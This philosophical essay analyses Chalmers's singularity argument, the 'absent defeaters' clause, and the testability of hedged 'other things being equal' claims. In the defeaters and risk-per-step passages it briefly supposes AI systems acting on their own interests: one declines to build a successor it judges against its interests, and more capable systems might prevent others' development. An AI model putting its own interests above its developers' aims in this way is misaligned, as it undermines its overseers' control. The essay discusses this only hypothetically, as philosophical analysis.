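# Defeaters to the singularity argument and the "absent defeaters" clause

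## What is the singularity argument, and what does "absent defeaters" mean?

According to the singularity argument, artificial intelligence will lead, within centuries and perhaps much sooner, to systems far more intelligent than any human. Its core comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual task. He noted that designing machines is one of those tasks. Such a machine could therefore design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one again, and the result would be what he called an "intelligence explosion".

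This works only if the design step repeats. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes that assumption explicit, and allows for cases where the repetition only speeds up progress by some multiple, or where the gains soon fizzle out. Good's argument also assumes that each machine that can build a better successor does so. But a war could destroy the factories, or the machine's owners could forbid the project. The phrase "absent defeaters" covers this gap between being able to build a successor and building it.

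### Chalmers's version

The phrase comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke Good's reasoning into numbered premises, so that opponents would have to say which step they reject. By "singularity" he means Good's intelligence explosion: a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems builds a more intelligent one. (Other writers use the word more loosely, for any technological change too fast to predict, or more strictly, for a point where speed and intelligence become infinite.) He needs three levels of machine intelligence:

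- AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is artificial intelligence more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

"AI" is therefore a narrower term here than in everyday speech; a program that does nothing but play chess does not qualify. The argument then runs:

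1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
2. If there is AI, then soon after, absent defeaters, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, then soon after, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.
4. So, before too long and absent defeaters, there will be AI++.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" adds two "soon afters" to one "before long", so it also means within centuries, though perhaps one century more. Chalmers chose these limits to be cautious. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. In 2010, Chalmers put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half. With limits this wide, an obstacle that delays AI by thirty years hardly affects the conclusion.

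### Why believe the premises?

Chalmers gives two arguments for premise 1. The first, from brain emulation, is that the brain is a machine, that people will before long be able to simulate its inner workings closely enough to reproduce roughly how a human behaves, and that such a simulation would be AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do it much faster. He later relied mainly on the emulation argument. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he accepted that a worry Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised about the evolution argument has force. Any creature able to ask how easily intelligence evolves will find that it evolved on its own planet, even if this took extraordinary luck, so its evolution on Earth is weaker evidence than it looks.

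Premise 2 depends on extendible methods, which are methods that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. A learning algorithm is a plausible example, because whoever has one that yields AI can improve the algorithm or train for longer. Ordinary human reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to extend it in this way. Brain emulation has the same limitation, since improving it only makes the copy of the brain more faithful. Emulation is the route that best supports premise 1, but it does not establish premise 2 by itself. Chalmers has to add a further step, which seems reasonable, that emulated brains running fast or in large groups would help people find an extendible method.

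Premise 3 is Good's reasoning as a mathematical induction. Call the first AI+ AI₁ and its creator, whether human or machine, AI₀. Let δ be the ratio of AI₁'s intelligence to AI₀'s. Since AI₁ is δ times as intelligent as its creator, suppose that it can design systems δ times as intelligent as the best its creator could design. Then it can build an AI₂ that is δ times as intelligent as itself. Absent defeaters, it does so, and the same reasoning applies to AI₂. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last (δ = 1.1), 49 generations raise intelligence more than a hundredfold. Chalmers gives a hundredfold increase as an example of what AI++ might require.

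The word "suppose" in that derivation introduces what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his example of how the thesis might fail, a 10 per cent gain leads to a gain of 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Even over endless generations, these gains would compound to only about 21 per cent above the starting point, so machines would keep getting more intelligent without ever reaching superintelligence.

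Chalmers's evidence for the thesis is fairly thin. He points out that the difference between Alan Turing and an average person is small on the scale of possible minds, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. But this is a single comparison between two humans, and the computer was not itself a more intelligent designer than Turing. Chalmers also concedes that if the thesis holds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one, so the measure has to match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. In his 2012 reply, he was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on the thesis, and thought that the success of his arguments might depend largely on it. The philosopher Thorstad has since objected, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, that the singularity hypothesis rests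 on growth assumptions without enough support.

Economists' growth models state the condition more exactly. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an explosion in AI software occurs if and only if a measure of returns is greater than one. Roughly, a 1 per cent rise in the level of the technology must raise the pace of further improvement by more than 1 per cent, and must keep doing so. Returns of exactly one give steady exponential growth, which does not count as an explosion. Chalmers requires only that each generation's gain be as large, in proportion, as the last. He gets the speed from a separate assumption that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than human brains. Still, the question is much the same in both cases: whether a gain in ability is enough to produce the next gain at full size.

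### What a defeater is

In all three supporting arguments, the clause "absent defeaters" links premises about what someone will be *able* to do (emulate a brain, extend a method, or design the next machine in the series) to a conclusion about what will exist. Chalmers stipulates that a defeater is whatever stops people or machines from "manifesting their capacities" to build further intelligent systems, where manifesting a capacity means using it.

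This rests on a principle he states in a footnote, that someone with the capacity and enough motivation to do something will do it in reasonably favourable circumstances. So if someone has the capacity but doesn't act, either the circumstances were not favourable enough or the motivation was too weak, and defeaters are divided into these two kinds.

Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances. A nuclear war, an accident with self-replicating nanotechnology (the "gray goo" of science fiction) or a disaster caused by AI systems themselves might set technology back enormously. Chalmers also includes shortages of energy, money and other resources, though he admits that a severe enough shortage might mean that the capacity was never there.

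A motivational defeater is a lack of desire to create the next system, or a desire to prevent it. Most people might not want AI or AI+ once it is close, or somebody might prevent its development by legal, financial or military means. An AI+ might also decline to build a successor, because its designers made it that way or because it concluded that a successor would be against its interests. Defeaters of either type could occur before AI, between AI and AI+, or between AI+ and AI++.

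Chalmers counts an obstacle as a defeater only if it stops a system from using a capacity the system has. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who reported on one of Chalmers's talks for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, read "absent defeaters" more broadly, as the absence of anything that may get in the way. Chalmers explicitly rejects that reading, which would make the argument nearly trivial.

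"Defeater" has a different meaning in epistemology, the theory of knowledge and justified belief, where it is a standard term. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021) associates the notion mostly with the philosopher John Pollock. His *Defeasible Reasoning* describes a defeater as information that can force a person to retract a conclusion without retracting the premises. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion false, such as seeing a black swan after concluding from many white ones that all swans are white. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference itself. Suppose an ornithologist reports that not all swans are white, and a reliable friend then warns that this ornithologist is incompetent. The warning removes a reason for believing the report, but it isn't evidence about the colour of swans.

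Some epistemologists count facts as defeaters, including facts the believer has never heard of. Even then, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* explains, the fact defeats the believer's claim to *know* something. A defeater in Chalmers's sense instead prevents an outcome. A nuclear war that ends computer research is one of his defeaters whether or not anybody foresaw it, and it doesn't refute his conclusion, since he claimed only that there would be superintelligence absent defeaters. Strong evidence that each generation of AI gains less than the one before would be a defeater in Pollock's sense, because it would take away a reason to believe premise 3. It would not be a defeater in Chalmers's sense, so his "absent defeaters" clause would not protect his argument from it.

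An older legal use of the term is closer to his. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described conditions that can defeat the claim that a contract exists, even when the standard definition of a contract is met. Fraud is one such condition. In this use too, the defeater is something that happened, and the rule it interferes with remains a good rule.

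### Structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles

Chalmers recognises three kinds of obstacle to a singularity, and defeaters are only one of them. He describes all three without the word "intelligence", since some people doubt that it refers to any single thing. His argument instead requires a self-amplifying capacity, one where having more of it brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it. Programming ability might be an example. This capacity must also correlate with other capacities that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, and the systems must use the capacities they have. Chalmers summarises this as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity", and each kind of obstacle is a way for one of the three terms to fail.

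Self-amplification could fail because of any of three structural obstacles. Humans might already be near the upper limit of possible intelligence, or much higher intelligence might be possible but humans might not be clever enough to start the process. The process might also start and then run into diminishing returns. Chalmers thinks it unlikely that evolution stopped close to the limit, and he thinks the arguments for premises 1 and 2 give some reason to expect the process to start. He worries most about diminishing returns, but thinks that a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would still have at least some of the same effects.

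Correlation obstacles arise if the capacity that explodes does not matter much. Machines might keep getting better at writing programs that write programs without getting better at physics or at making peace. Chalmers calls the extent of correlation an open question, but he suspects there will be enough, partly because a superb designer can build something with an ability that the designer lacks.

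Only manifestation obstacles count as defeaters, so they are the only obstacles that the clause "absent defeaters" sets aside. A structural obstacle makes one of the premises false. A correlation obstacle lets some capacity explode but removes the reason to care about it. Two exchanges in the 2012 reply illustrate the difference. The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that humanity may destroy itself through disease, environmental damage or weapons before it reaches a singularity. Chalmers answered that this may or may not be so, and that he was happy enough with the limited conclusion that there would be a singularity absent defeaters. The computer scientist Drew McDermott suggested that the gains might shrink from one generation to the next and approach a limit. Chalmers could not set that aside as a defeater. He had to defend the proportionality thesis, and he admitted that he had no knockdown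 argument that AI++ is possible.

In 2010, Chalmers judged manifestation obstacles to be the most serious of the three kinds, and motivational defeaters to be the most likely defeaters. This is consistent with his later remark that everything may depend on the proportionality thesis, because the soundness of the argument depends on that thesis, while the arrival of superintelligence depends on the defeaters as well. He gives only brief reasons for ranking motivation above circumstance. He thinks foreseeable energy supplies should last for many generations of AI+, and that AI+ systems would probably find ways to exploit more, though he cannot exclude a disaster. He regards the motives of future people and machines as hard to predict. A single AI+ that badly wanted to create greater AI+ might be enough to set off the explosion if it came first, but other AI+ systems might hold it in check if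 they already existed. He also doubts that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. So although he takes defeaters to be the most serious threat to a singularity, he thinks it "far from obvious" that there will be any.

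## Does the clause make the argument trivial?

Pigliucci's broad reading of "absent defeaters" comes from a talk Chalmers gave at the City University of New York in 2009, before his paper came out. By Pigliucci's account, when someone asked what a defeater was, Chalmers said it was almost any human or natural obstacle to the development of AI. Pigliucci wrote that this reduces the whole argument to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)". One of his readers made the same point by joking that racing cyclists, who have been getting faster for a century, will at some point pedal through the sound barrier, absent defeaters.

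Pigliucci made his objection conditional. It holds, he said, if nobody provides a classification and analysis of the defeaters. Chalmers provided both in the published paper, where he rejects the broad definition because it would make the conclusion "near-trivial". So the two men agree about what the broad definition would do to the argument, and disagree about whether it is the right definition. (Chalmers doesn't explain the "near". Perhaps he had in mind that superintelligence could fail to arrive within centuries just because progress was slow, without anything preventing it.)

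Air resistance and the limits of human legs are why no cyclist can ride at 1,200 kilometres an hour. They don't stop cyclists from using an ability they already have, so they aren't defeaters under Chalmers's narrower definition, and the clause doesn't set them aside. Anyone who predicted supersonic cycling "absent defeaters" would still have to show that cyclists could do it.

### Three readings and four futures

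There are at least three ways to read "absent defeaters":

- On the broad reading, a defeater is anything that prevents superintelligence.
- On the capacity reading, a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using a capacity they have to create intelligent systems.
- On the list reading, the only defeaters are those on a closed list: disasters, resource limits, disinclination and active prevention.

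The capacity reading is the official one. The opening of the 2012 reply gives some support to the list reading, because Chalmers writes there that superintelligent systems will exist within centuries "unless certain specific defeating conditions obtain". But a few pages later he repeats the open definition and introduces his examples with "including", so the earlier phrase is probably a loose summary. The list reading is still worth testing because it would make his claim much bolder.

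The table shows which of four futures would refute the claim that, absent defeaters, there will be superintelligence within centuries. In all four, several centuries pass without superintelligence. In the first, a nuclear war permanently ends computer research. In the second, a treaty against building AI+ holds throughout. In the third, research stalls even though researchers are keen, money and energy are plentiful, and nobody interferes. In the fourth, superintelligence fails to appear for a reason nobody had thought of.

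| Future | Broad reading | Capacity reading | List reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Not refuted | Not refuted | Not refuted |
| Lasting treaty | Not refuted | Not refuted | Not refuted |
| Keen, well-funded research stalls | Not refuted | Refuted | Refuted |
| Unforeseen obstacle | Not refuted | Depends on whether the capacity was there | Refuted, unless it fits a heading on the list |

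No possible future would refute the claim on the broad reading, which is Pigliucci's complaint in another form. The capacity reading differs most clearly in the case of the stalled research. Chalmers's principle is that capable people do something if they want it enough and circumstances are favourable. These researchers wanted to succeed and had good conditions but still failed, so they must have lacked the capacity, and at least one of his premises was false. It was premise 1 if they never reached AI, premise 2 if they never got beyond human level, and premise 3 if they built AI+ and the gains then ran out. A defender could still insist that there was a hidden shortage of money or that the funders were half-hearted. Hedged claims in general have this difficulty, but the defender would at least have to give some evidence of the shortage.

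The war case is less simple than it looks in the table. A war that comes before anyone can emulate a brain stops people from acquiring that ability, not from using it. Chalmers's emulation argument has a premise that people will have this capacity, and the "absent defeaters" clause isn't attached to it. Taken literally, an early war would make the premise false. He clearly doesn't intend that, since his first example of a defeater is a nuclear war that sets back technological capacity. The easiest repair is to count the ability to do the necessary research as a capacity too. If he is right, people already have that ability, and the war stops them from using it. The repair doesn't make the stalled research a defeater, since people who try for centuries in good conditions and fail didn't have even that ability.

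On the capacity reading, whether an unforeseen obstacle is a defeater depends on what it does. Suppose that every firm wants to build the next system, but each owns a patent that the others need, and they never agree on terms. This is an unfavourable circumstance that keeps capable people from acting, so it is a defeater on the capacity reading. On the list reading it refutes the claim, because nobody is trying to prevent AI and there is no disaster, shortage or lack of desire. Suppose instead that someone discovers a law of computation that limits how far any system can improve on its designer. This is equally unforeseen, but it means that the capacity was never there, so it refutes the claim on both readings.

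In practice, the list reading may be less strict than this suggests, because the headings are so broad. Prinz, for example, proposed that humans are probably living in a computer simulation, and that whoever runs it is likely to destroy them before they create AI++ and become a threat. Few people would have listed that as an obstacle to AI research. Chalmers disputes the reasoning but readily classifies the event as a catastrophe, which is one of his defeaters.

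People can easily slip from the capacity reading to the broad one. In *Introduction*, which opens a journal issue on Chalmers's paper, Awret (2012) correctly defines defeaters in terms of capacities that systems fail to realise. A few pages later, he reports that the writer Pamela McCorduck thinks "structural defeaters" are more likely than motivational ones. His definition rules out structural defeaters, because a structural obstacle means the capacity is missing. If such obstacles counted as defeaters, diminishing returns would be one, the stalled research would no longer refute anything, and Pigliucci would be right.

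### Where the empirical weight falls

The capacity reading avoids triviality, but the step from having a capacity to using it is still deliberately trivial. In the emulation argument, Chalmers moves from "we will have the capacity to emulate the brain" to "there will be AI" by claiming that, absent defeaters, systems will manifest their relevant capacities, a claim he calls definitional. He similarly derives the step from one generation to the next from three claims. He labels two of them definitional, namely that each system in the series is more intelligent than its creator and that, absent defeaters, it will use its capacities to create intelligent systems. Only the third, the proportionality thesis, is substantive.

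There may be a small gap even in the definitional step. A basketball player who is able to make a free throw, wants to make it and has nobody in the way will still sometimes miss. If we count the miss as an unfavourable circumstance, then bad luck is a defeater. If we don't, then "absent defeaters, they will do it" is a good generalisation but not a definition. I don't think this matters much when there are decades to keep trying, and presumably Chalmers wouldn't either.

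The clause lets Chalmers argue that people and machines will have the capacities without settling whether anything will stop them from using them. Both remain empirical questions. He says that considerations internal to artificial intelligence cannot rule out a nuclear war or a ban on the research, though people might argue on other grounds about how likely these are. He also says that opponents should specify which obstacle they expect, and that anyone who predicts a singularity outright must argue that there will be no obstacles or defeaters.

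Pigliucci also complained that Chalmers's talk gave no positive reasons for his premises. This complaint is more important than the one about the clause, because the step from capacity to outcome has no empirical content, so the conclusion is only as well supported as the claims about capacity. Chalmers does argue for those claims in the paper, though his case for the proportionality thesis is thin.

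In Chalmers's series, the capacity to build each system belongs to the system before it. If a treaty stops the series at the twelfth generation, nobody ever has the capacity to build the fourteenth. So it would be a mistake to shorten the conclusion to "within centuries, people will be able to build superintelligence".

### One clause, many generations

Premise 3 states the "absent defeaters" condition once, but the induction behind it needs the condition to hold at every generation, because a lasting defeater at any step would end the series. Chalmers answers the worry that proportionality may not hold forever by limiting the number of steps he needs, and gives 100 as an illustration.

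Suppose that a lasting defeater has a chance p of arising at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance of completing k steps without one is then (1 − p)^k. If p is 1 per cent and k is 100, this is about 37 per cent, so the series is more likely than not to end early. If p is 5 per cent, the chance of completing the same 100 steps is below 1 per cent. The risk per step would have to be around 0.1 per cent for that chance to be about 90 per cent.

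These figures depend heavily on what counts as a step. With gains of 10 per cent, as in the earlier example, a hundredfold increase takes 49 steps, and at a 1 per cent risk per step the chance of completing them all is 61 per cent. If intelligence doubles at each step, seven steps are enough and the chance is 93 per cent. But a developer could release the same improvement as one large step or several small ones, and that choice alone presumably wouldn't change the risk of nuclear war.

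For many defeaters, risk per year is a more natural measure than risk per generation. Chalmers expects later steps to be faster, and in his extreme case each generation works twice as fast as the one before. If the first takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so the whole series fits into four years however many generations it has. (He notes that physics would stop this from continuing indefinitely.) At a 1 per cent risk per year, the total risk over those four years is about 4 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for 100 generations at 1 per cent each. Most of the danger would then come before the series begins. At the same yearly rate, a hundred-year wait for the first AI would itself carry a 63 per cent risk.

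It is also doubtful that the risks at each step are independent, especially those that concern motives. Chalmers points out that the values of AI systems may constrain the values of the systems they create. If the first AI+ wants a more intelligent successor and passes this desire on, disinclination is mainly a risk at the first step. In the limiting case, all hundred steps share a single 1 per cent risk, so the total risk is 1 per cent.

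Other considerations raise the risk for later generations. More capable systems could cause worse disasters, and they might be better at preventing others from building successors. A system might also see that a successor is against its interests when its less intelligent predecessors had missed this. So 37 per cent is not an estimate, but the calculation does show that "a defeater is unlikely at any given step" is a much weaker claim than "defeaters are unlikely". An unhedged prediction of superintelligence requires the stronger claim.

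### Is the conclusion too weak to matter?

The economist Robin Hanson's complaint was nearly the opposite of Pigliucci's. He thought the conclusion was true, but so weak that it follows from extrapolating history. According to Awret, Hanson accepts all three premises but relies more on long-run exponential trends than on Good's recursive argument, and thinks the ability of a whole civilisation matters rather than that of individual systems.

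By Hanson's figures, the human population doubled roughly every hundred thousand years when people lived by foraging and every thousand years when they farmed, and the world economy has doubled about every fifteen years over the last century. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to a few months or less, and he thought it should start within a century or so if it was coming at all. He also pointed to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores of about three points per decade. He argued that at many mental tasks civilisation is already as far beyond its ancestors of a hundred thousand years ago as they were beyond a mouse.

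Chalmers answered that Hanson was ignoring the time limit. Three IQ points per decade come to 90 points in 300 years, which might produce people at the level of AI+ but not AI++. Economic and cultural growth is more powerful, but by Hanson's account it took a hundred thousand years to produce a gain as large as the one from mouse to human, and Chalmers saw no argument for expecting another within centuries.

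The point about IQ seems right. The point about growth is less fair, because Hanson did offer a reason to expect a speed-up, which is that growth has sped up twice before. Two earlier jumps are weak evidence for a third, and we can't tell from them what would cause it. If the cause turned out to be machines that design better machines, Hanson's extrapolation would come true through the process Chalmers describes, and the argument about that process would be worth having after all.

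Hanson also hedges his forecast. He expects all this "if historical trends continue", and he allows that they may not. A nuclear war that destroyed industry would break his trend too. His hedge is broader than Chalmers's because it also covers diminishing returns in AI research. If returns diminished, Chalmers would have to admit that one of his premises was false.

### A narrower hedge

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) made a similar claim with a much shorter condition in *The Future of Humanity*. His "Technological Completion Conjecture" is that if scientific and technological development does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He argues that general progress makes neglected technologies easier to develop, until even a tiny effort is enough.

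He anticipated the charge of triviality and said that the conjecture "is not tautological". It would be false if some technology is physically possible but too difficult for people to develop, however long they try. It would also be false if people could have developed some technology but never do, even though research in general continues. Someone can also accept the conjecture while expecting science to stop.

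Suppose that the ability to build superintelligence is one of these capabilities. A nuclear war that ended science would refute neither the conjecture nor Chalmers's claim. A permanent ban on AI research would refute the conjecture if the rest of science continued and the ban kept people from ever obtaining the ability. It would not refute Chalmers's claim, because he counts such a ban as a defeater. Bostrom's condition therefore exempts fewer possible futures, and it is easier to check, since anyone can see whether science has stopped.

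But Bostrom also claims less than Chalmers. He adds that obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it, so a world that learned how to build superintelligence but never built it would not be a counterexample. His conjecture also has no deadline. After five centuries of failed research, a supporter could still say that the technology was coming, whereas Chalmers would have been wrong if there had been no defeaters.

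## When can a claim hedged by "other things being equal" be tested?

A claim about what happens absent defeaters can be refuted only if somebody can establish that there were no defeaters. Philosophers of science have studied the same difficulty in claims hedged by "other things being equal" (in Latin, *ceteris paribus*), which are common in economics, psychology and biology. Earman and Roberts (1999) give the example that when demand for something rises and supply stays the same, its price rises, unless something interferes. Suppose a band becomes famous after booking a small hall. Far more people now want tickets and the hall is no bigger, but the price stays at £20 because the band has told the promoter not to raise it. Economists wouldn't give up the law of demand over this, but it is hard to say exactly what the law then claims.

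Lange (1993) put the difficulty as a dilemma in *Natural Laws and the Problem of Provisos*. If the law has no exceptions, the concert refutes it. If it holds only when nothing relevant interferes, and nobody specifies what is relevant, it seems to amount to the claim that prices rise except when they don't. Listing exceptions such as price controls, a promoter who fears bad publicity, or a broken ticketing website doesn't help much, because the list has no obvious end.

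Lange traced the dilemma to the philosopher Carl Hempel, who never stated it in quite that form. Hempel (1988), in *Provisoes*, considered what follows from the theory of magnetism when someone breaks a bar magnet in two and hangs the halves close together on long threads. They should swing into a straight line. But a strong magnetic field from elsewhere could turn them parallel to each other, and a draught could also spoil the result. The theory doesn't exclude draughts, so anyone who makes the prediction also assumes, usually without mentioning it, that nothing else is acting on the magnets. Hempel called such assumptions provisos.

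A failed prediction doesn't show which of several assumptions was wrong. Hempel thought that provisos raise a worse problem, because even a complete set of theoretical principles doesn't imply the prediction, so a failed prediction doesn't strictly refute them. Making the prediction probabilistic doesn't help, since the theory of magnetism, for example, doesn't specify how often draughts occur.

"Absent defeaters" resembles a proviso in that Chalmers's premises about AI contain no figures for how often wars or bans occur, so no probability of superintelligence follows from them. But economists already know of exceptions to the law of demand, whereas nobody has yet seen a defeater stop AI from becoming AI+. Without its clause, the singularity argument would be a much riskier prediction about a single course of history, but it would not be known to be false.

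### Explaining every exception

The philosophers Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed in 1995 that a hedged claim has content if each of its exceptions has an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) sets out their conditions for "other things being equal, As are Bs". A and B must be the sort of properties that can appear in laws. Every A must either be a B or fail to be one because of some factor for which there is evidence besides the failure itself. The claim must also explain something itself. Pietroski and Rey compare the hedge to a cheque that promises an explanation for every exception. If an explanation can't be found, the cheque was bad from the start, and so was the claim.

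In the concert example, the band's written instructions to the promoter would be enough evidence that something interfered, but the price's failure to rise would not. Most of Chalmers's defeaters would easily meet this standard of independent evidence. A nuclear war or a treaty leaves plenty of evidence besides the absence of superintelligence. Disinclination is harder to document, but surveys, budgets and cancelled projects would be evidence of it.

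Foolish claims also meet this standard. Earman and Roberts objected, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that it admits the claim that spherical bodies conduct electricity, other things being equal. A rubber ball doesn't conduct, but its molecular structure explains why, and chemists have independent evidence of that structure. *Ceteris Paribus Lost* (Earman, Roberts and Smith, 2002) gives the similar example that white substances are safe for people to consume. There is presumably a good chemical explanation of why each poisonous white powder is poisonous, but whiteness has nothing to do with safety. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz proved that the standard requires little more than that the events have deterministic causes that someone could identify independently. This makes it too strict as well as too lenient, since a radioactive atom's failure to decay in a given hour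 may have no such cause.

Foolish claims of this kind about AI are easy to construct. One is that any country with a chess club will have superintelligence within a century, other things being equal. Every country that fails will have had too few chips, too little money or no researchers, and historians will be able to document the reason.

Pietroski and Rey's rule is also lenient in a more damaging way, because it can excuse the singularity argument even when premise 3 is false. Suppose that researchers measure diminishing returns from one generation of AI to the next. Diminishing returns would explain why superintelligence never arrived, and the measurements would be evidence for this explanation separate from the fact that it never arrived. The rule would therefore excuse the argument. Chalmers's own definition would not, because under it a missing capacity is not a defeater. The argument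 passes Pietroski and Rey's test, but this means little unless its defenders also apply Chalmers's definition.

### Can anyone test an open-ended hedge?

Earman and colleagues think that no such rule can rescue hedged laws. Suppose that all Fs are Gs, other things being equal, and that something is an F. It doesn't follow that it is a G, or even that it has some probability of being one, because other things may not be equal. A prediction requires the further assumption that nothing is interfering. If people can check that assumption, they can write it into the law, which then no longer needs a hedge. If they can't, the prediction depends on an untestable assumption, so in both cases the hedged law itself remains untested.

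They illustrate the first possibility with an example of Lange's. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in its temperature, unless someone is hammering on one end, or it is in a rigid case, and so on. Lange thought this list of exceptions was endless. Earman and colleagues replied that anyone using the vocabulary of physics can complete it in a few words, by saying that the law holds if there are no external stresses on the boundary of the bar.

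Chalmers's definition resembles a condition of this kind because it covers every defeater in one phrase, but it is harder to check. An engineer can measure the stress on a bar without measuring how much it has lengthened, whereas it is harder to measure the capacity to build AI+ without seeing whether anyone builds it. A checkable substitute might be that there will be AI+ if human-level AI has existed for fifty years, spending on improving it has never fallen below some stated sum, no major government has banned the work, and no disaster has interrupted it. That claim is testable and has no open-ended clause. But Chalmers hasn't asserted it, and a single unlisted obstacle could refute it even if he is right about capacities. His hedged conclusion therefore fails Earman and colleagues' criterion, though the substitute would pass.

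They still see a use for hedged sentences. They suggest reading an oncologist's claim that smoking causes cancer, other things being equal, as shorthand for a body of testable findings. For instance, smokers get lung cancer more often than other people, and normal cells turn cancerous at a higher rate when exposed to certain compounds in tobacco smoke. In the same way, "absent defeaters, there will be AI++" could be shorthand for Chalmers's claims about capacity, which have no such clause and can be tested without knowing whether there will be a war. This is probably the best reply available to a defender of Chalmers. It gives up only the step from capacity to outcome, which had no empirical content anyway.

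Lange (2002), in *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?*, defended open-ended hedges more directly. He argued that a list ending in "or something like that" can be perfectly clear to people who understand why the other items are on it. For example, only aristocrats were commissioned as officers in the eighteenth-century British navy, unless a man was an aristocrat's protégé, had been exceptionally gallant as an ordinary sailor, or benefited from fraud, or something like that. A historian who knows the period can tell whether a new case resembles these. Lange requires that people be able to justify counting a factor as interference without first finding out whether the prediction came true. He contrasts this with a runner who says he can run a four-minute mile unless the track is muddy, or he is injured, or something like that. When the runner fails on a good track in perfect health, he gives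 the excuse that the race was held on the third Sunday in March.

Chalmers's clause meets this standard fairly well, because he gives examples of defeaters and says what they have in common. If insurers refused to cover AI laboratories and the laboratories closed, anyone could class this with his example of prevention by financial means, whether or not AI+ later appeared somewhere else. "Researchers were pursuing the wrong approach" is unlike his examples, since people who don't know how to build AI+ lack the capacity to build it, at least for now. But Lange also thinks that a hedged law can be tested honestly because researchers agree on how to apply it. Economists have had much practice with the law of demand, whereas nobody has had any in deciding why a civilisation failed to produce superintelligence. Disagreement seems likely, particularly about shortages, which Chalmers admits could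 be classed either way.

### Tendencies and capacities

John Stuart Mill thought that properly stated laws have no exceptions. A balloon seems to violate the law that heavy bodies fall to the ground, but Mill says, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the real law is that they "tend to fall". The philosopher Nancy Cartwright developed this idea into an account of capacities. When physicists isolate a factor in the laboratory, they learn about messier situations only if the factor has the same capacity outside the laboratory. Lipton (1999), in *All Else Being Equal*, similarly argued that some hedged laws describe stable dispositions, which are present even when they have no visible effect. Glass is fragile even while it sits safely on a shelf. On this reading, demand for concert tickets pushes the price up even while the band holds it down, and the prices touts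 charge outside the hall would be evidence of that pressure.

This reading suits the singularity argument best, since Chalmers already describes defeaters as preventing systems from manifesting their capacities. It also suggests a way to test the argument without waiting for an explosion. Earman and colleagues discuss one of Cartwright's examples, the Gravity Probe B experiment. Physicists put spinning gyroscopes in space and eliminated, or allowed for, everything else that could turn them, so that they could attribute any remaining turning to the curvature of spacetime. Researchers could test the proportionality thesis in a similar way. They could give two AI systems, one 10 per cent more intelligent than the other, the same chips, data, budget and time, and have each design the best successor it can. According to the thesis, the more intelligent system's successor should be at least 10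 per cent more intelligent than the other's. If over many trials it were only 5 per cent more intelligent, this would be evidence against the thesis at that level of intelligence, regardless of what governments did in the meantime.

Such an experiment would need a measure of intelligence that both sides accept, which may be the hardest part, but it would not need a list of defeaters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes comparative hedges, which require that other factors stay the same, from exclusive hedges, which require that interfering factors are absent. "Absent defeaters" is an exclusive hedge. The experiment with two designers needs little more than a comparative hedge, and scientists can test comparative claims by randomising, even when they don't know all the other factors.

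Lipton raised a serious objection to his own view. To call a glass fragile is to say that it would break if dropped, other things being equal, so the word "fragile" reintroduces the hedge. He tentatively answered that such words get their meaning from standard examples, background theory and the real kinds of thing in the world, even if nobody can list the exact conditions for breaking. This works reasonably well for glass, which everyone has seen break, but it helps less with the capacity for an intelligence explosion because there are no standard examples of it.

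Physicists have a rule for adding forces, so if they know all the forces on a body, they can work out how it will move. There is no comparable rule for combining an AI system's capacity to build a successor with a government's determination to stop it. On the dispositional reading, then, people can test the individual claims about capacity one step at a time, but no forecast follows from them.

### Normal conditions

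Some philosophers read "other things being equal" as "normally". According to Schurz, "normally birds can fly" implies that most birds can fly, which anyone can check by counting. He restricts this account to living things and their products, and bases it on evolution: birds that could not usually do what they need to do would not have survived. Wolfgang Spohn holds that a hedged law applies under the conditions that "normally, usually, mostly obtain" in the small part of the universe where people live. On either account, the law of demand becomes fairly easy to test, because economists can look at many markets and see whether prices usually rise when demand does.

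The singularity argument doesn't pass on this reading. We know of only one technological civilisation, so we can't count how many get from AI to AI++. Schurz's evolutionary reason for expecting a regularity doesn't apply, because failing to build superintelligence doesn't cause a civilisation to die out. And "normally there will be AI++" implies that defeaters are unusual, which Chalmers doesn't try to prove.

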